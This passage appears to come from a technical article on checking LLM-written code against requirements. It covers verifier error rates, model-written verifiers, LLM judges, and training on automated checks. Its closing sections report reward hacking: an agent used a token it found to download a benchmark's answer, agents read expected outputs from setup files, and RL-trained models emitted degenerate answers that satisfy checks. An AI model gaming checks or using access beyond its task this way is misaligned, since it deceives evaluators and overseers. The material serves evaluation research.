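Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, extends this to results. No procedure can correctly decide, for all programs, any property of what they compute that some programs have and others lack, such as "returns the correct word counts". The theorem doesn't cover the use of `Counter` directly, because a program that uses `Counter` and one that doesn't can compute the same thing, so the argument about P is necessary.

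Neither result rules out checking whether a program's text contains a call, because that doesn't depend on what the program will do. Developers can also use checks whose kind of error they know in advance. Rejecting every program that mentions `open` will reject some harmless ones, and tracing one run will miss some violations.

Another option is to accept only programs simple enough to check. Python code can look up a function by a name it assembles while running, as in `getattr(builtins, "op" + "en")`, which a search for `open` would miss. A verifier can reject any submission that uses `getattr`, `eval` or `exec`. A word counter doesn't need them, so this rule rejects few correct programs. Time limits are a similar compromise. A ten-second limit may reject a program that was about to finish counting the words in a small file, but no user would wait that long.

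### When most alarms are false

Suppose that 95% of a model's outputs comply with a rule. The verifier wrongly rejects 5% of the compliant ones and detects 90% of the violations. Among 1,000 outputs, 950 comply and 50 don't, so the verifier raises about 48 false alarms and 45 real ones. The share of alarms that are false is

$$
P(\text{compliant} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.0475}{0.0925} \approx 0.51
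$$

About 51% of the alarms are false, even though both error rates look low. The measured violation rate is 9.25%, while the true rate is 5%. If the model were worse and only half its outputs complied, about 5% of the same verifier's alarms would be false.

Even if the verifier caught every violation, 49% of the alarms would still be false. Cutting the false reject rate from 5% to 1% would lower that share to 17%. A pass from the original verifier is much more reliable than an alarm, since only about 5 of 907 passes would be violations. It therefore makes sense for a person to review the roughly 92 programs that raise alarms, instead of all 1,000, and to sample a few of the passes for missed violations.

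### Verifiers written by models

Writing a verifier like this for every prompt takes time, so developers increasingly ask a model to do it. In October, *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. An agent received the same instruction and environment as someone solving the task, and wrote a program that had to accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The researchers then ran the program on solutions the agent had no access to.

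The benchmark has 222 tasks and 4,993 such solutions. In 47 of the tasks, the solution is a change to real code. The others concern an agent's tool calls or the state in which it leaves a simulated environment, such as a shop. Some valid solutions reach the goal in a different way, and some invalid ones are deliberate attempts to fool a verifier.

All 19 models wrote verifiers that were better at rejecting than at accepting. The share of invalid solutions that they rejected ranged from 79.2% to 96.3%, but the share of valid ones that they accepted ranged from only 21.1% to 70.2%. The main score adds the two percentages and subtracts 100, so a verifier that always gives the same answer scores zero:

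| Model | Valid solutions accepted (%) | Invalid solutions rejected (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4 | 94.6 | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7 | 86.3 | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2 | 83.2 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8 | 96.0 | 52.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7 | 82.5 | 14.2 |

On the code tasks alone, the models accepted an average of 40.2% of valid changes. Kimi K3 did best, accepting 79.5% of valid changes and rejecting 97.5% of invalid ones. The software that ran the agent also affected scores, but not in a consistent direction. Compared with the common setup, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 12.2 points higher in Claude Code, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.6 points lower in OpenAI's Codex.

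With GPT-6 Astra's error rates and the 95% compliance of the earlier example, about 87% of alarms would be false. Many of these would be easy to notice, because most false alarms come from verifiers that reject every solution to their task. Such verifiers caused between 88% and 96% of all false rejections in detailed records for nine models, and they made up about a third of the verifiers that GPT-6 Astra wrote in a separate set of trials. A developer can detect such a verifier by running it on one correct solution.

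Yin and colleagues also read the code of selected verifiers to find out what had gone wrong. One came from Qwen3.7 Plus, for a task that involved calling a DNA-analysis tool. The tool's definition makes the argument `mutation_type` optional, with "insertion" as the default, so a call may leave it out. The verifier looked up each argument like this:

```python
actual_val = actual_args.get(key, "")
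```

If the argument was missing, the verifier compared an empty string with "insertion" and rejected the call, even though the argument was optional. It rejected four of the nine valid solutions for this reason. The model had tested its verifier, but every valid example it wrote included the argument. Using the tool's default value in the comparison instead of an empty string would have fixed the mistake.

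In another task, the solver had to fix a bug in Django. GPT-6 Astra's verifier rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`, apparently to stop solvers from tampering with the tests. But Django keeps ordinary source code in some of these files, and all four valid solutions changed one of them. The model's own valid example changed a different file, so its tests passed. In Claude Code, the same model wrote a verifier without that rule, which accepted all four valid solutions and still rejected all ten invalid ones.

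A third verifier, also from GPT-6 Astra, used an AST search much like the one above but rejected any program that contained an import. It rejected a valid solution with two imports without running it. Yin and colleagues only partly blame the model, because its instructions didn't fully specify what form the solution code could take.

Yin and colleagues call such conditions unjustified checks. These are the counterpart of overspecified tests. Running the verifier on more solutions of the same kind doesn't expose them. Yin and colleagues recommend tracing each condition back to the instructions and testing it with a solution that differs in some permitted way. For `count_words`, that would mean adding the aliased import and the helper function to the verifier's own tests. They chose their cases to explain failures, so the cases don't show how common each mistake is.

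Human-written verifiers also had faults. Before the experiment, Yin and colleagues screened the original verifiers of 267 tasks and discarded 45 tasks because of confirmed defects. In 35 of these, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. One of their screening methods, mutation testing, is easy to copy. They removed or altered one check at a time in a verifier and required the verdict to change for at least one solution in the test set. If a developer deletes the `open()` check from the word-count verifier and every example still gets the same result, the examples don't test the ban on `open()`.

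### Learning checks from labelled outputs

A model that writes a verifier from the instructions alone has to guess which mistakes to expect. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, instead gave it examples of outputs already labelled right or wrong. The model first proposes several small sets of Python functions, each of which checks one property. The system measures how well each set predicts the labels, picks a promising one, and shows the model some of its false accepts and false rejects. The model diagnoses the errors and proposes up to three revised sets, and the cycle repeats 20 times. To decide which set to revise next, the system computes

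$$
\text{F1} + \alpha \cdot \text{exploration} - \beta \cdot \text{number of functions} + \gamma \cdot \text{feasibility}
$$

F1 is a standard measure of predictive accuracy that penalises both false positives and false negatives. In the results below, a perfect score is 100. The exploration term favours sets that the search has rarely revised. Feasibility is 1 if the set correctly classifies more than half of the right outputs and more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise, which guards against verifiers that reject everything.

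The final sets had between one and six functions. On LiveCodeBench's programming problems, where each program was labeled correct or incorrect, the F1 of GPT-5.4's checks rose from 47.4 to 79.6, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed at 37.8. The largest gain, from 30.1 to 85.1, was on a benchmark of function calls.

These scores are probably too high, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tuned and scored the checks on the same labelled outputs. They also ran the finished checks on answers to the same problems from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4's programming checks held up, at 78.7, but its function-call checks scored 49.7, no better than its first attempt.

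Because the learned checks are based on labels rather than requirements, they can also misjudge compliance. The best set for programming problems includes sensible functions that check whether the answer parses and whether it defines the required method. The second uses a text pattern, so a comment containing the right `def` could satisfy it. Another function fails any answer that contains phrases such as "probably", "maybe" or "let's try". Such phrases may well indicate that the model was struggling, so the check can help predict failure. But no problem forbids them, and a correct `count_words` with the comment `# probably UTF-8` would fail the check. A developer auditing compliance would have to remove checks like this, however well they predict the labels.

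The functions are ordinary Python and always give the same verdict on the same input. But a language model extracts some of the facts they use, such as the final answer, so the whole process is less predictable than the functions alone. When GPT-4.1 could call these checks before submitting its answer, its accuracy rose from 39.0% to 42.9% on programming problems and from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench, which tests instruction following.

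### When the harness is at fault

A good check can still give the wrong verdict if the test harness, the software that runs it, has a bug. This happened in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), which studied whether a model's own tests are enough evidence to release its code. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small Python services from written specifications, five times each, and tested its own work. A fresh session of the same model then wrote independent tests, first from the specification alone and later with access to the code.

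To compare the two sets of tests, Sion and April ran them on versions of the services with 46 planted faults. The independent tests found 95.4% of the faults on average, and the builder's own found 85.1%. The builder had often handled a subtle interaction correctly without testing it, so its tests would not have caught a later change that broke it. Tests written by GPT-5.5 did no better than the builder's own, though one pair of models is too few to tell whether using a different provider helps in general.

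The independent tests worked much less well as a condition for release. Every finished program passed the researchers' hidden tests, but in 14 of the 15 runs at least one independent test wrongly failed the program, which would have blocked its release.

One fault in the harness accounted for 282 of the 323 invalid tests. In pytest, a common testing tool for Python, one test function can run several times with different arguments. The harness called every function without arguments, so these tests crashed with a `TypeError` before checking anything. Sion and April counted them as invalid because they also crashed on the reference implementation.

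Rerunning the tests properly reduced the number of blocked runs from 14 to 8, and leaving out the tests that still failed on the reference implementation reduced it to 2. In both remaining runs, a test required the service to accept passwords with characters that can't be encoded, which the specification neither demanded nor ruled out. Depending on how the independent tests were written, between 0.7% and 2.3% of them really misjudged correct behaviour, compared with the 7% to 11% first measured.

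In one run, before the researchers had noticed the problem, the builder received the crashes as evidence of bugs in its program, replied that the test functions were missing their arguments, and left its code unchanged. Sion and April conclude that a harness should reject evidence it can't run instead of reporting it as a failure. A verifier therefore needs a third result, besides pass and fail, for checks that didn't finish. Without one, a missing test file or an exhausted time budget is reported the same way as a broken rule, and anyone who turns a project's written rules into automatic checks will correct code that already complied.

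## Checking code against the specification with a language model

Suppose the `count_words` prompt also included the line "Follow the style of the existing module." A linter can check part of this, such as the docstring format, once somebody has worked out the module's conventions and written them as rules. It is much harder to write a program that checks whether the new function handles errors the way the module's other functions do. A person could judge this by reading the code, and an LLM judge can try to do the same.

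Benchmarks for coding agents divide the checks between programs and language-model judges. Zhu and colleagues use programs to check limits on imports and on the number of changed files, but need a judge to decide whether an agent reported its work faithfully. Wen and colleagues use scripts to check keywords and exact values, and a judging agent that can explore the repository and the finished build before it decides. In *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of rules for coding agents, a judge contributed to about 87% of the verdicts, so the scores depend heavily on how good that judge is.

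### One requirement, one verdict

"Follow the style of the existing module" is too broad for a single verdict, because code can match the module in some ways and not in others. It works better to split it into questions with a yes-or-no answer and give the judge the evidence for one at a time:

```text
Requirement: count_words must signal a missing file in the same way as
the other functions in textstats.py.
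Evidence: textstats.py before the change; the new function.
Judge only this requirement. Do not add conditions that it does not state.
Quote the lines that decide the question. Then answer "met", "not met"
or "unclear".
```

If the requirement concerns how an agent worked, the evidence must also include a record of its actions. People label a sample of the cases the LLM judged, without seeing its verdicts, and the developer compares the two sets of labels. It is safer to use a judge from a different family than the model that wrote the code. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of invented packages and functions, lists a preference for their own output among the known biases of LLM judges.

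Human labeling needs rules too. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, told their annotators not to add requirements and not to count a planned action as a completed one. They also removed about 6% of their source criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as "use the most up-to-date information" with no date specified.

### Cohen's kappa

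The share of cases on which a judge and people agree can be misleading when most answers are the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$
\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}
$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement we would expect if the judge and the people answered independently but each kept their own rates of "yes" and "no". Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

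*CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write tools for analysing code, compares a judge with the majority of three people. One set of 100 cases came out like this:

| | People: yes | People: no |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: yes | 21 | 3 |
| Judge: no | 2 | 74 |

The judge and the people agreed on 95 of the 100 cases, so *p<sub>o</sub>* = 0.95. The judge answered "yes" 24% of the time and the people 23%, so *p<sub>e</sub>* = 0.24 × 0.23 + 0.76 × 0.77 ≈ 0.64. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.86. A judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the people on 77 cases, but its kappa would be 0.

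Agreement is usually lower when judges check whether an agent followed its instructions. The judges that Do and colleagues tested agreed with people on only 68.5% to 72% of such cases, compared with up to 98% on some other checks. Huang and colleagues report 69.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.52 from an earlier version of their setup. When they replaced their GPT-5.2 judge with Claude Opus 4.7, the two judges agreed on 62.1% of 116 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.16. Individual agents' pass rates changed by up to 40 percentage points, though each rate is based on only about ten verdicts.

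### Judges that reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, asked three models whether programs met their written descriptions, without giving them tests to run. The roughly 700 programs were the reference solutions from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (a small set of classic algorithms). All were correct, so the right answer was always "yes". With a direct prompt, which asked only for "yes" or "no", GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the HumanEval solutions, Gemini 2.0 Flash 59.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 78.0%.

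When a longer prompt also asked for an explanation, and for corrected code if the model found a fault, the acceptance rate on HumanEval fell to 11.0% for GPT-4o, 53.0% for Gemini and 67.0% for Claude.

The successor, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, March 2026), added a buggy version of every program, which made it possible to measure both kinds of error. The table gives the results for HumanEval.

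| Model | Correct code rejected: verdict only (%) | With explanation (%) | With explanation and fix (%) | Buggy code accepted: verdict only (%) | With explanation and fix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
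| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 17.1 | 6.1 |

The longest prompt made all five models stricter, so they caught a few more bugs but rejected many more correct solutions. On MBPP, it cut the number of buggy solutions GPT-4o accepted from 19 to almost none and raised the number of correct solutions it rejected from 184 to 451. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects and made Gemini and Mistral slightly less likely to reject correct HumanEval code. The direction of these changes is more reliable than the rates. With the direct prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of HumanEval's correct solutions in the 2025 study but 26.2% in the later one.

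Jin and Chen call the problem over-correction. A model asked to explain and repair faults tends to assume that the code has some. Their longest prompt asks for the verdict first, and for an explanation and a fix only if the verdict is "no". If the model follows this order, its explanation can't have misled it, because the verdict came first. The instructions themselves seem to shift the verdict, perhaps because they describe at length what to do after a "no" but include nothing to do after a "yes".

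Of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, 48.2% were claims of a logic error, often without an input that would expose it. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description. For example, a judge might reject `count_words` for leaving punctuation attached to words, even though the prompt's definition of a word allows it.

The 2025 study also tried a prompt that has the model summarise what the description requires, separately summarise what the code does, and then compare the two. GPT-4o's acceptance rate on HumanEval rose from 52.4% to 85.4%, but Gemini's on MBPP fell from 66.5% to 62.5%. The study included no buggy programs, so part of the gain may come from the model judging more leniently. The successor study proposes running tests on both the original program and the model's "corrected" version before anyone acts on a rejection.

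### Current models that accept wrong patches

Newer judges can have the opposite bias. In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written patches (sets of code changes) to Django for *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* Two of the researchers work for a company that makes a tool for such reviews. The models could read the repository and run their own tests, and were told to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. All 90 patches had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests or a closer comparison with the official fix.

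| Model | Wrong patches accepted: low effort (%) | Medium effort (%) | High effort (%) | Correct patches rejected, range over efforts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67 | 47 | 45 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65 | 60 | 49 | 6–9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78 | 64 | 51 | 6–20 |

Effort is a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. For Opus, medium effort was nearly as good as high effort and cost about 20% less.

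Some of these false accepts may be sound judgments. A model later labelled the 55 wrong patches by whether the user's report required the tested behaviour. By its labels, the report clearly required that behaviour for only 6 patches and didn't require it for 32. Opus at high effort accepted 1 of the 6 and 17 of the 32. Across all settings, 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch described the defect that made it wrong. Accepting the patch anyway makes sense if the report didn't ask for the tested behaviour.

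This experiment differs from Jin and Chen's in its models, tools, instructions and code, so comparing the two can't establish why the balance of errors reversed. A patch that has already passed one set of tests is also likely to have subtler faults than a program with a planted bug. But some models are more inclined to accept than others. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on definitions of technical terms instead of code. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model to accept most of the correct definitions (74.6%), but it rejected only 48.4% of one of two kinds of falsified definition, while GPT-5.2 rejected about 94% of that kind.

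### RuVerBench: detailed criteria for coding agents

RuVerBench, which Peng and colleagues introduced in June 2026, tests judges on single criteria like the one about missing files. In each of its 843 coding cases, the judge gets one criterion and the full record of an agent's work, which averages 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people labelled the whole benchmark, which also has a part about research reports. They agreed on 90.4% of the labels (kappa 0.81) and settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

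The agents had met 698 of the 843 coding criteria, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 83% of the time. The benchmark therefore uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that the judge accepts and the share of violated criteria that it rejects. A judge that always answered "yes" would score 50% on this measure. The overall score averages the four categories in the table.

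| Judge | Overall (%) | System and project rules (%) | Tool use (%) | Planning (%) | Requested task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.4 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 92.6 | 86.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.5 | 87.3 | 90.3 | 83.7 | 84.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.0 | 89.0 | 81.8 | 82.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.3 | 87.3 | 85.8 | 81.4 | 82.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 72.1 | 87.8 | 86.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.1 | 75.6 | 73.6 | 74.4 | 84.9 |
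| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7 | 55.2 | 72.0 | 62.8 | 56.8 |

The two groups of people scored an average of 90.5% against the final labels, so the best model judge did almost as well. The judges' mistakes came mainly from accepting partial evidence or adding conditions to the criterion. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding tasks, while Gemini and Opus tended to be too permissive. On average, any two of these three models shared only about a fifth of their errors, which suggests that a second opinion from a different model would often help.

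Checking several criteria in one call saves money, but it sharply lowered accuracy on the coding tasks. Peng and colleagues tested this with six models on a fifth of the benchmark. GLM-5.1's accuracy fell by 4.9 points with two criteria per call and by 35.4 with five, while Kimi K2.6's fell by 20.0 with only two. All six models were less accurate with four or five criteria per call. The exact losses are uncertain because a fifth of the coding cases would include only about 30 violated criteria. On research reports, which are much shorter, the losses were small and some models improved.

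Majority voting asks the same judge several times and takes the most common answer. If a judge is right about a criterion with probability *p*, three independent votes give the right majority with probability

$$
p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)
$$

If each vote has a 0.8 chance of being right, the majority of three independent votes is right with probability of about 0.90, but if each has a 0.3 chance, the majority is right with probability of only 0.22. Voting therefore corrects occasional mistakes but makes persistent ones more likely. In the coding tasks, five votes changed the six models' scores by between −0.1 and +4.3 points, and further votes added little. GPT-OSS-120B lost 3.6 points with nine votes because it was usually wrong on about a fifth of the criteria, and voting removed its occasional right answers.

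Instructing the judge to accept only explicit and complete compliance raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so a prompt that works for one judge may not work for another.

### When the code doesn't parse

In November 2026, Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, repeated an earlier evaluation of Qwen-2.5-7B and two further-trained versions of it on 421 problems from HumanEval and MBPP. In the original run, 0.42% of the answers from one trained version were empty or invalid Python. In the repeat, which used the released copy of that model, the figure was 66.9%. Nearly all the invalid answers had a bracket error, as in this line:

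```text
for i in range(1, len(numbers))):
```

Fetanat couldn't establish the cause, but the possibilities include a corrupted model file and a fault in loading it. Yet pass@32, counting the judge's approval as a pass, fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%.

The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, received the problem, a reference solution and the model's full response. It had to reply with only 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and it couldn't run any code. It approved 60.6% of the invalid answers and 83.4% of the valid ones. It may have approved so many invalid answers because an answer with an extra bracket still looks much like the reference solution.

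On single attempts, the judge approved 84.1% of the original model's answers and 68.1% of the damaged model's. Pass@32 hid most of the difference the judge detected, because a problem passes if the judge approves any one of 32 answers. In a separate test, Fetanat added an extra bracket to nearly every answer from the undamaged model. The judge's pass@32 was still 91.9%, although none of the altered programs could run.

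A parser should therefore run before the judge. It takes almost no time, doesn't execute the code, and rejects every answer of this kind. Requiring a successful parse as well as the judge's approval cut the damaged model's single-attempt score from 68.1% to 27.6%. A current judge that reasons before it answers might notice more of the brackets, but relying on it is unnecessary because Python can check the syntax.

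Code that parses can still be wrong. With 128 attempts per problem, the damaged model produced an answer that parsed and that the judge approved for 66.5% of problems, but it produced one that passed the tests for only 28.3%. Part of that gap arises because MBPP's prompts leave out the function name that its tests call. When Fetanat supplied the names, the original model's pass@128 on MBPP rose from 12.5% to 79.4%.

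### When a judge adds information

A language-model judge is most useful where a check depends on meaning that a program can only approximate. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) sorts later changes to code by their purpose, such as fixing a fault or improving working code. Keyword rules reached a kappa of 0.38 against 618 human labels, while three language models reached 0.69 to 0.71. The keyword rules indicated that people change code written by the agents Copilot and Codex for different reasons than code written by humans, but none of the model-based methods showed such a difference.

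Where a program can check a requirement, a language-model judge mostly adds errors. In one RuVerBench case, an agent had to read a file before editing it. The agent created a file and then edited it without reading it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted this. A search of the agent's recorded actions would have found the violation. The judge in *Refusing the Impossible* matched human labels on 94% of 138 responses, but most of the disagreements concerned code that called an invented function from a real package, and a program could check whether the function exists. The 94% may also be too high, because the researchers rechecked only the labels that differed from the judge's. Shen and colleagues point out that such rechecking can raise the measured agreement but not lower it.

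A judge can also review the alarms of an imperfect verifier. The verifier in the earlier example checked 1,000 outputs, of which 950 complied, and raised about 48 false alarms and 45 real ones. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on both compliant and noncompliant code. If it checked all 1,000 outputs by itself, it would raise 95 false alarms and 45 real ones, so 68% of its alarms would be false.

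If the judge reviewed only the verifier's alarms, it would clear about 43 of the 48 false ones, and about 11% of the remaining alarms would be false. It would also wrongly clear four or five real violations, in addition to the five the verifier had missed. These estimates assume the judge and the verifier make unrelated mistakes. If both misread the same ambiguous requirement, the review would help much less.

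## Training on automated checks, and passing a check without meeting the request

Developers also use verifiers to train models. A verifier can select the examples a model learns from, or score the model's own attempts so that training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A gap that causes a verifier to misjudge one program in an audit can teach a model to write many more programs like it when the verifier is used in training.

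### Keeping only the examples that pass

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes the simpler use of automated checks. The developers paired writing tasks, such as essays, tutorials and emails, with one to five constraints from a list of 37 types, including required keywords, paragraph counts and capitalisation. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B answered each prompt, and the developers kept a response only if it passed a program's check for every constraint. After they removed duplicate prompts, 8.6 million documents remained for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

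This filter needs no judge, but it accepts a dull or mistaken essay that has the right number of paragraphs. Fewer responses pass when a constraint is difficult, so the filtered data will tend to contain the fewest examples of the constraints that models most need to practise.

Developers can also use requirements to generate code examples. *ExecVerify* (2026) goes through Python's built-in types and their methods, prompting a model for code that must contain each one. Later prompts add nested calls and loops. These requirements are meant to vary the training programs, and the reward for writing code is still the share of tests passed.

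### Rewarding the share of constraints met

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model typically writes several responses to the same prompt, a program or another model gives each one a score called a reward, and training raises the probability of responses that score above the group's average. For prompts with several constraints, the usual reward is instruction-level compliance, the share of them that the response meets:

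$$
r(c, y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(c_i, y)
$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if response *y* passes the verifier for constraint *c<sub>i</sub>* and 0 otherwise.

Such rewards improve compliance. *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) used programs to check 23 types of constraint and a trained model to estimate compliance with 25 others, such as style. Training raised IFEval scores from 43.6% to 65.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 73.9% to 78.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) trains on 29 constraint types and tests on the 58 held-out types in IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark, to detect the kind of overfitting they found.

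The alternative is an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 only if the response meets every constraint. A weak model may never meet all five constraints in a prompt. If every response in the group scores zero, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a proof checker gave programs partial credit based on how many required statements about them it could prove. A model trained with this reward reached a verified rate of 93.5% on code generation, compared with 71.0% with an all-or-nothing reward. The two rewards did about equally well on a task that involved repairing annotations.

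But the share of constraints met doesn't show which ones the response met. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, call this reward ambiguity, because two responses can earn the same score while breaking different rules. They remove the unmet constraints from the prompt and train on the failed response as a success under the shorter prompt. For instance, if the prompt bans `open()`, a correct `count_words` that calls it becomes a good example for the same prompt without the ban. Similarly, according to *Beyond Binary* (2026), rewarding the share of tests passed favours gains on easy tests over progress on hard ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) keeps an all-or-nothing reward for contest problems to avoid models exploiting partial credit.

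Neither reward helps if the checks leave out the request itself. Suppose a developer rewards only the five requirements about form and means in the `count_words` prompt. Response A contains a correct program but begins with a friendly sentence. Response B puts this between exact tags:

```python
from collections import Counter

def count_words(path: str) -> dict[str, int]:
    return dict(Counter())
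```

The function never reads the file and always returns an empty dictionary, but it meets all five requirements.

| Reward | A: correct, with a friendly sentence | B: always empty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the five constraints | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| All five or nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Share of six checks, with the tests as the sixth | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Share of the five constraints, but 0 if the tests fail | 0.80 | 0 |

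Training on either of the first two rewards would make the useless program more likely. Counting the tests as one more check only produces a tie. The last reward ranks the responses correctly, but it gives no credit for good formatting on problems the model can't yet solve, so training signal is scarce again.

Some recent work on code combines rewards in this way. *CVeDRL* (2026) trains a model to write unit tests. One reward requires the tests to be in a final Python code block and to contain a class derived from `unittest`, which an AST search checks for. Another reward depends on how the tests run. *CodeScaler* (2026) scores programs with a learned model, so it accepts code only from a single block, checks that it parses and penalises failed extraction. In *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (2026), the prompt includes constraints on the algorithm, and a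 structural check rejects programs that differ too much from the reference solution to be compared with it.

These constraints mainly keep the training process working. So far, few experiments seem to train on a broad range of code constraints and report both compliance and correctness. SWE-IF found that correctness usually falls when a prompt adds rules, but it didn't train models on those rules.

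### Honest failure, literal reading or gaming

Reward hacking, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines it, occurs when a model improves a measured objective by exploiting omissions or flaws in the measure instead of improving the intended outcome. A response that passes a check without meeting the request may fit this description, but it may also have a more ordinary explanation:

| Explanation | Example | Evidence that would support it |
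|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | `count_words` counts characters because `.split()` is missing | The mistake also appears when the prompt has no constraints and nothing rewards it |
| Literal reading | The program avoids `open()` by reading the file with `io.FileIO` | The wording allows it, and the model stops doing it when the prompt explains the purpose |
| Output shaped to the checker | The function returns stored counts for the known test file | No reasonable reading of the request allows it, and the code depends on details of the check |

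If the developer meant the ban on `open()` to cover `io.FileIO` too, they should fix the wording before blaming the model. Stored answers are different, because anyone who asks for a word counter wants it to work on more than one file.

The output often isn't enough to decide between these explanations. If a program calls `Counter` and discards the result, the call could come from a literal reading of the request, an attempt to satisfy the verifier or an abandoned draft. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. Its monitor checks for values copied from the visible tests or for fixed return values that could not work on other inputs.

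*EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports of reward hacking state whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, what rule was used to identify exploits, and whether the behaviour persisted once the loophole was closed. The last item is especially useful because, if B's empty dictionaries disappear as soon as the reward includes tests, the model could probably have written the function all along.

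The record of a coding agent's actions can provide more direct evidence. The K2-Horizon developers audited their largest model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, where it had passed 500 of 712 attempts. An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the full records and flagged 24 of the passes. Counting these as failures would lower the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%. In eight of the flagged passes, the agent had read the expected answer in setup files, and in four it had downloaded the benchmark's own solution. Only two involved manipulating the tests.

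In one flagged attempt, the agent had to recover data from an encrypted database log, but opening the database deleted the log. The agent found a GitHub access token in its environment, located the task in the benchmark's public repository, downloaded a copy of the log and decrypted it to recover all 11 records. The final database looked like the result of an honest recovery, so only the record of the agent's actions showed what had happened.

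RL may make such behaviour more common. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a version trained further with RL, did so 13.9% of the time. The survey calls this suggestive because it covers one model family. The task itself can also encourage such behaviour. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini found that models sometimes satisfied the tests when the tests contradicted the specification.

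### When compliance rises and answers get worse

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, October 2026) measured how rewarding only compliance with a constraint affects the rest of the answer. It used prompts from IFBench, each consisting of a request and an added constraint. Programs checked whether the response met the constraint, and an LLM judge separately rated from 1 to 10 how well it answered the request. These are general requests, not programming tasks with tests, although one asks for an explanation of a Python function.

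That prompt also prohibited repeating any word more than five times. Before RL, the model gave a short explanation that met the constraint and scored 7 for quality. After RL with the verifier reward, its entire answer was "config", which also met the constraint but scored 1.

Models already in wide use show the same weakness. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for quality on one request with no added constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and scored 2.00. Among the leading models tested, those that complied more tended to give worse answers. Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because the judge's criteria include depth and a limit on repeated words rules out most long explanations.

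To measure the effect of the reward itself, Yoon and colleagues trained three small models, two of them both with and without hidden reasoning, which makes five versions with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The averages were:

| Training | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Verifier reward alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| Calibrated reward | 34.64 | 4.59 |

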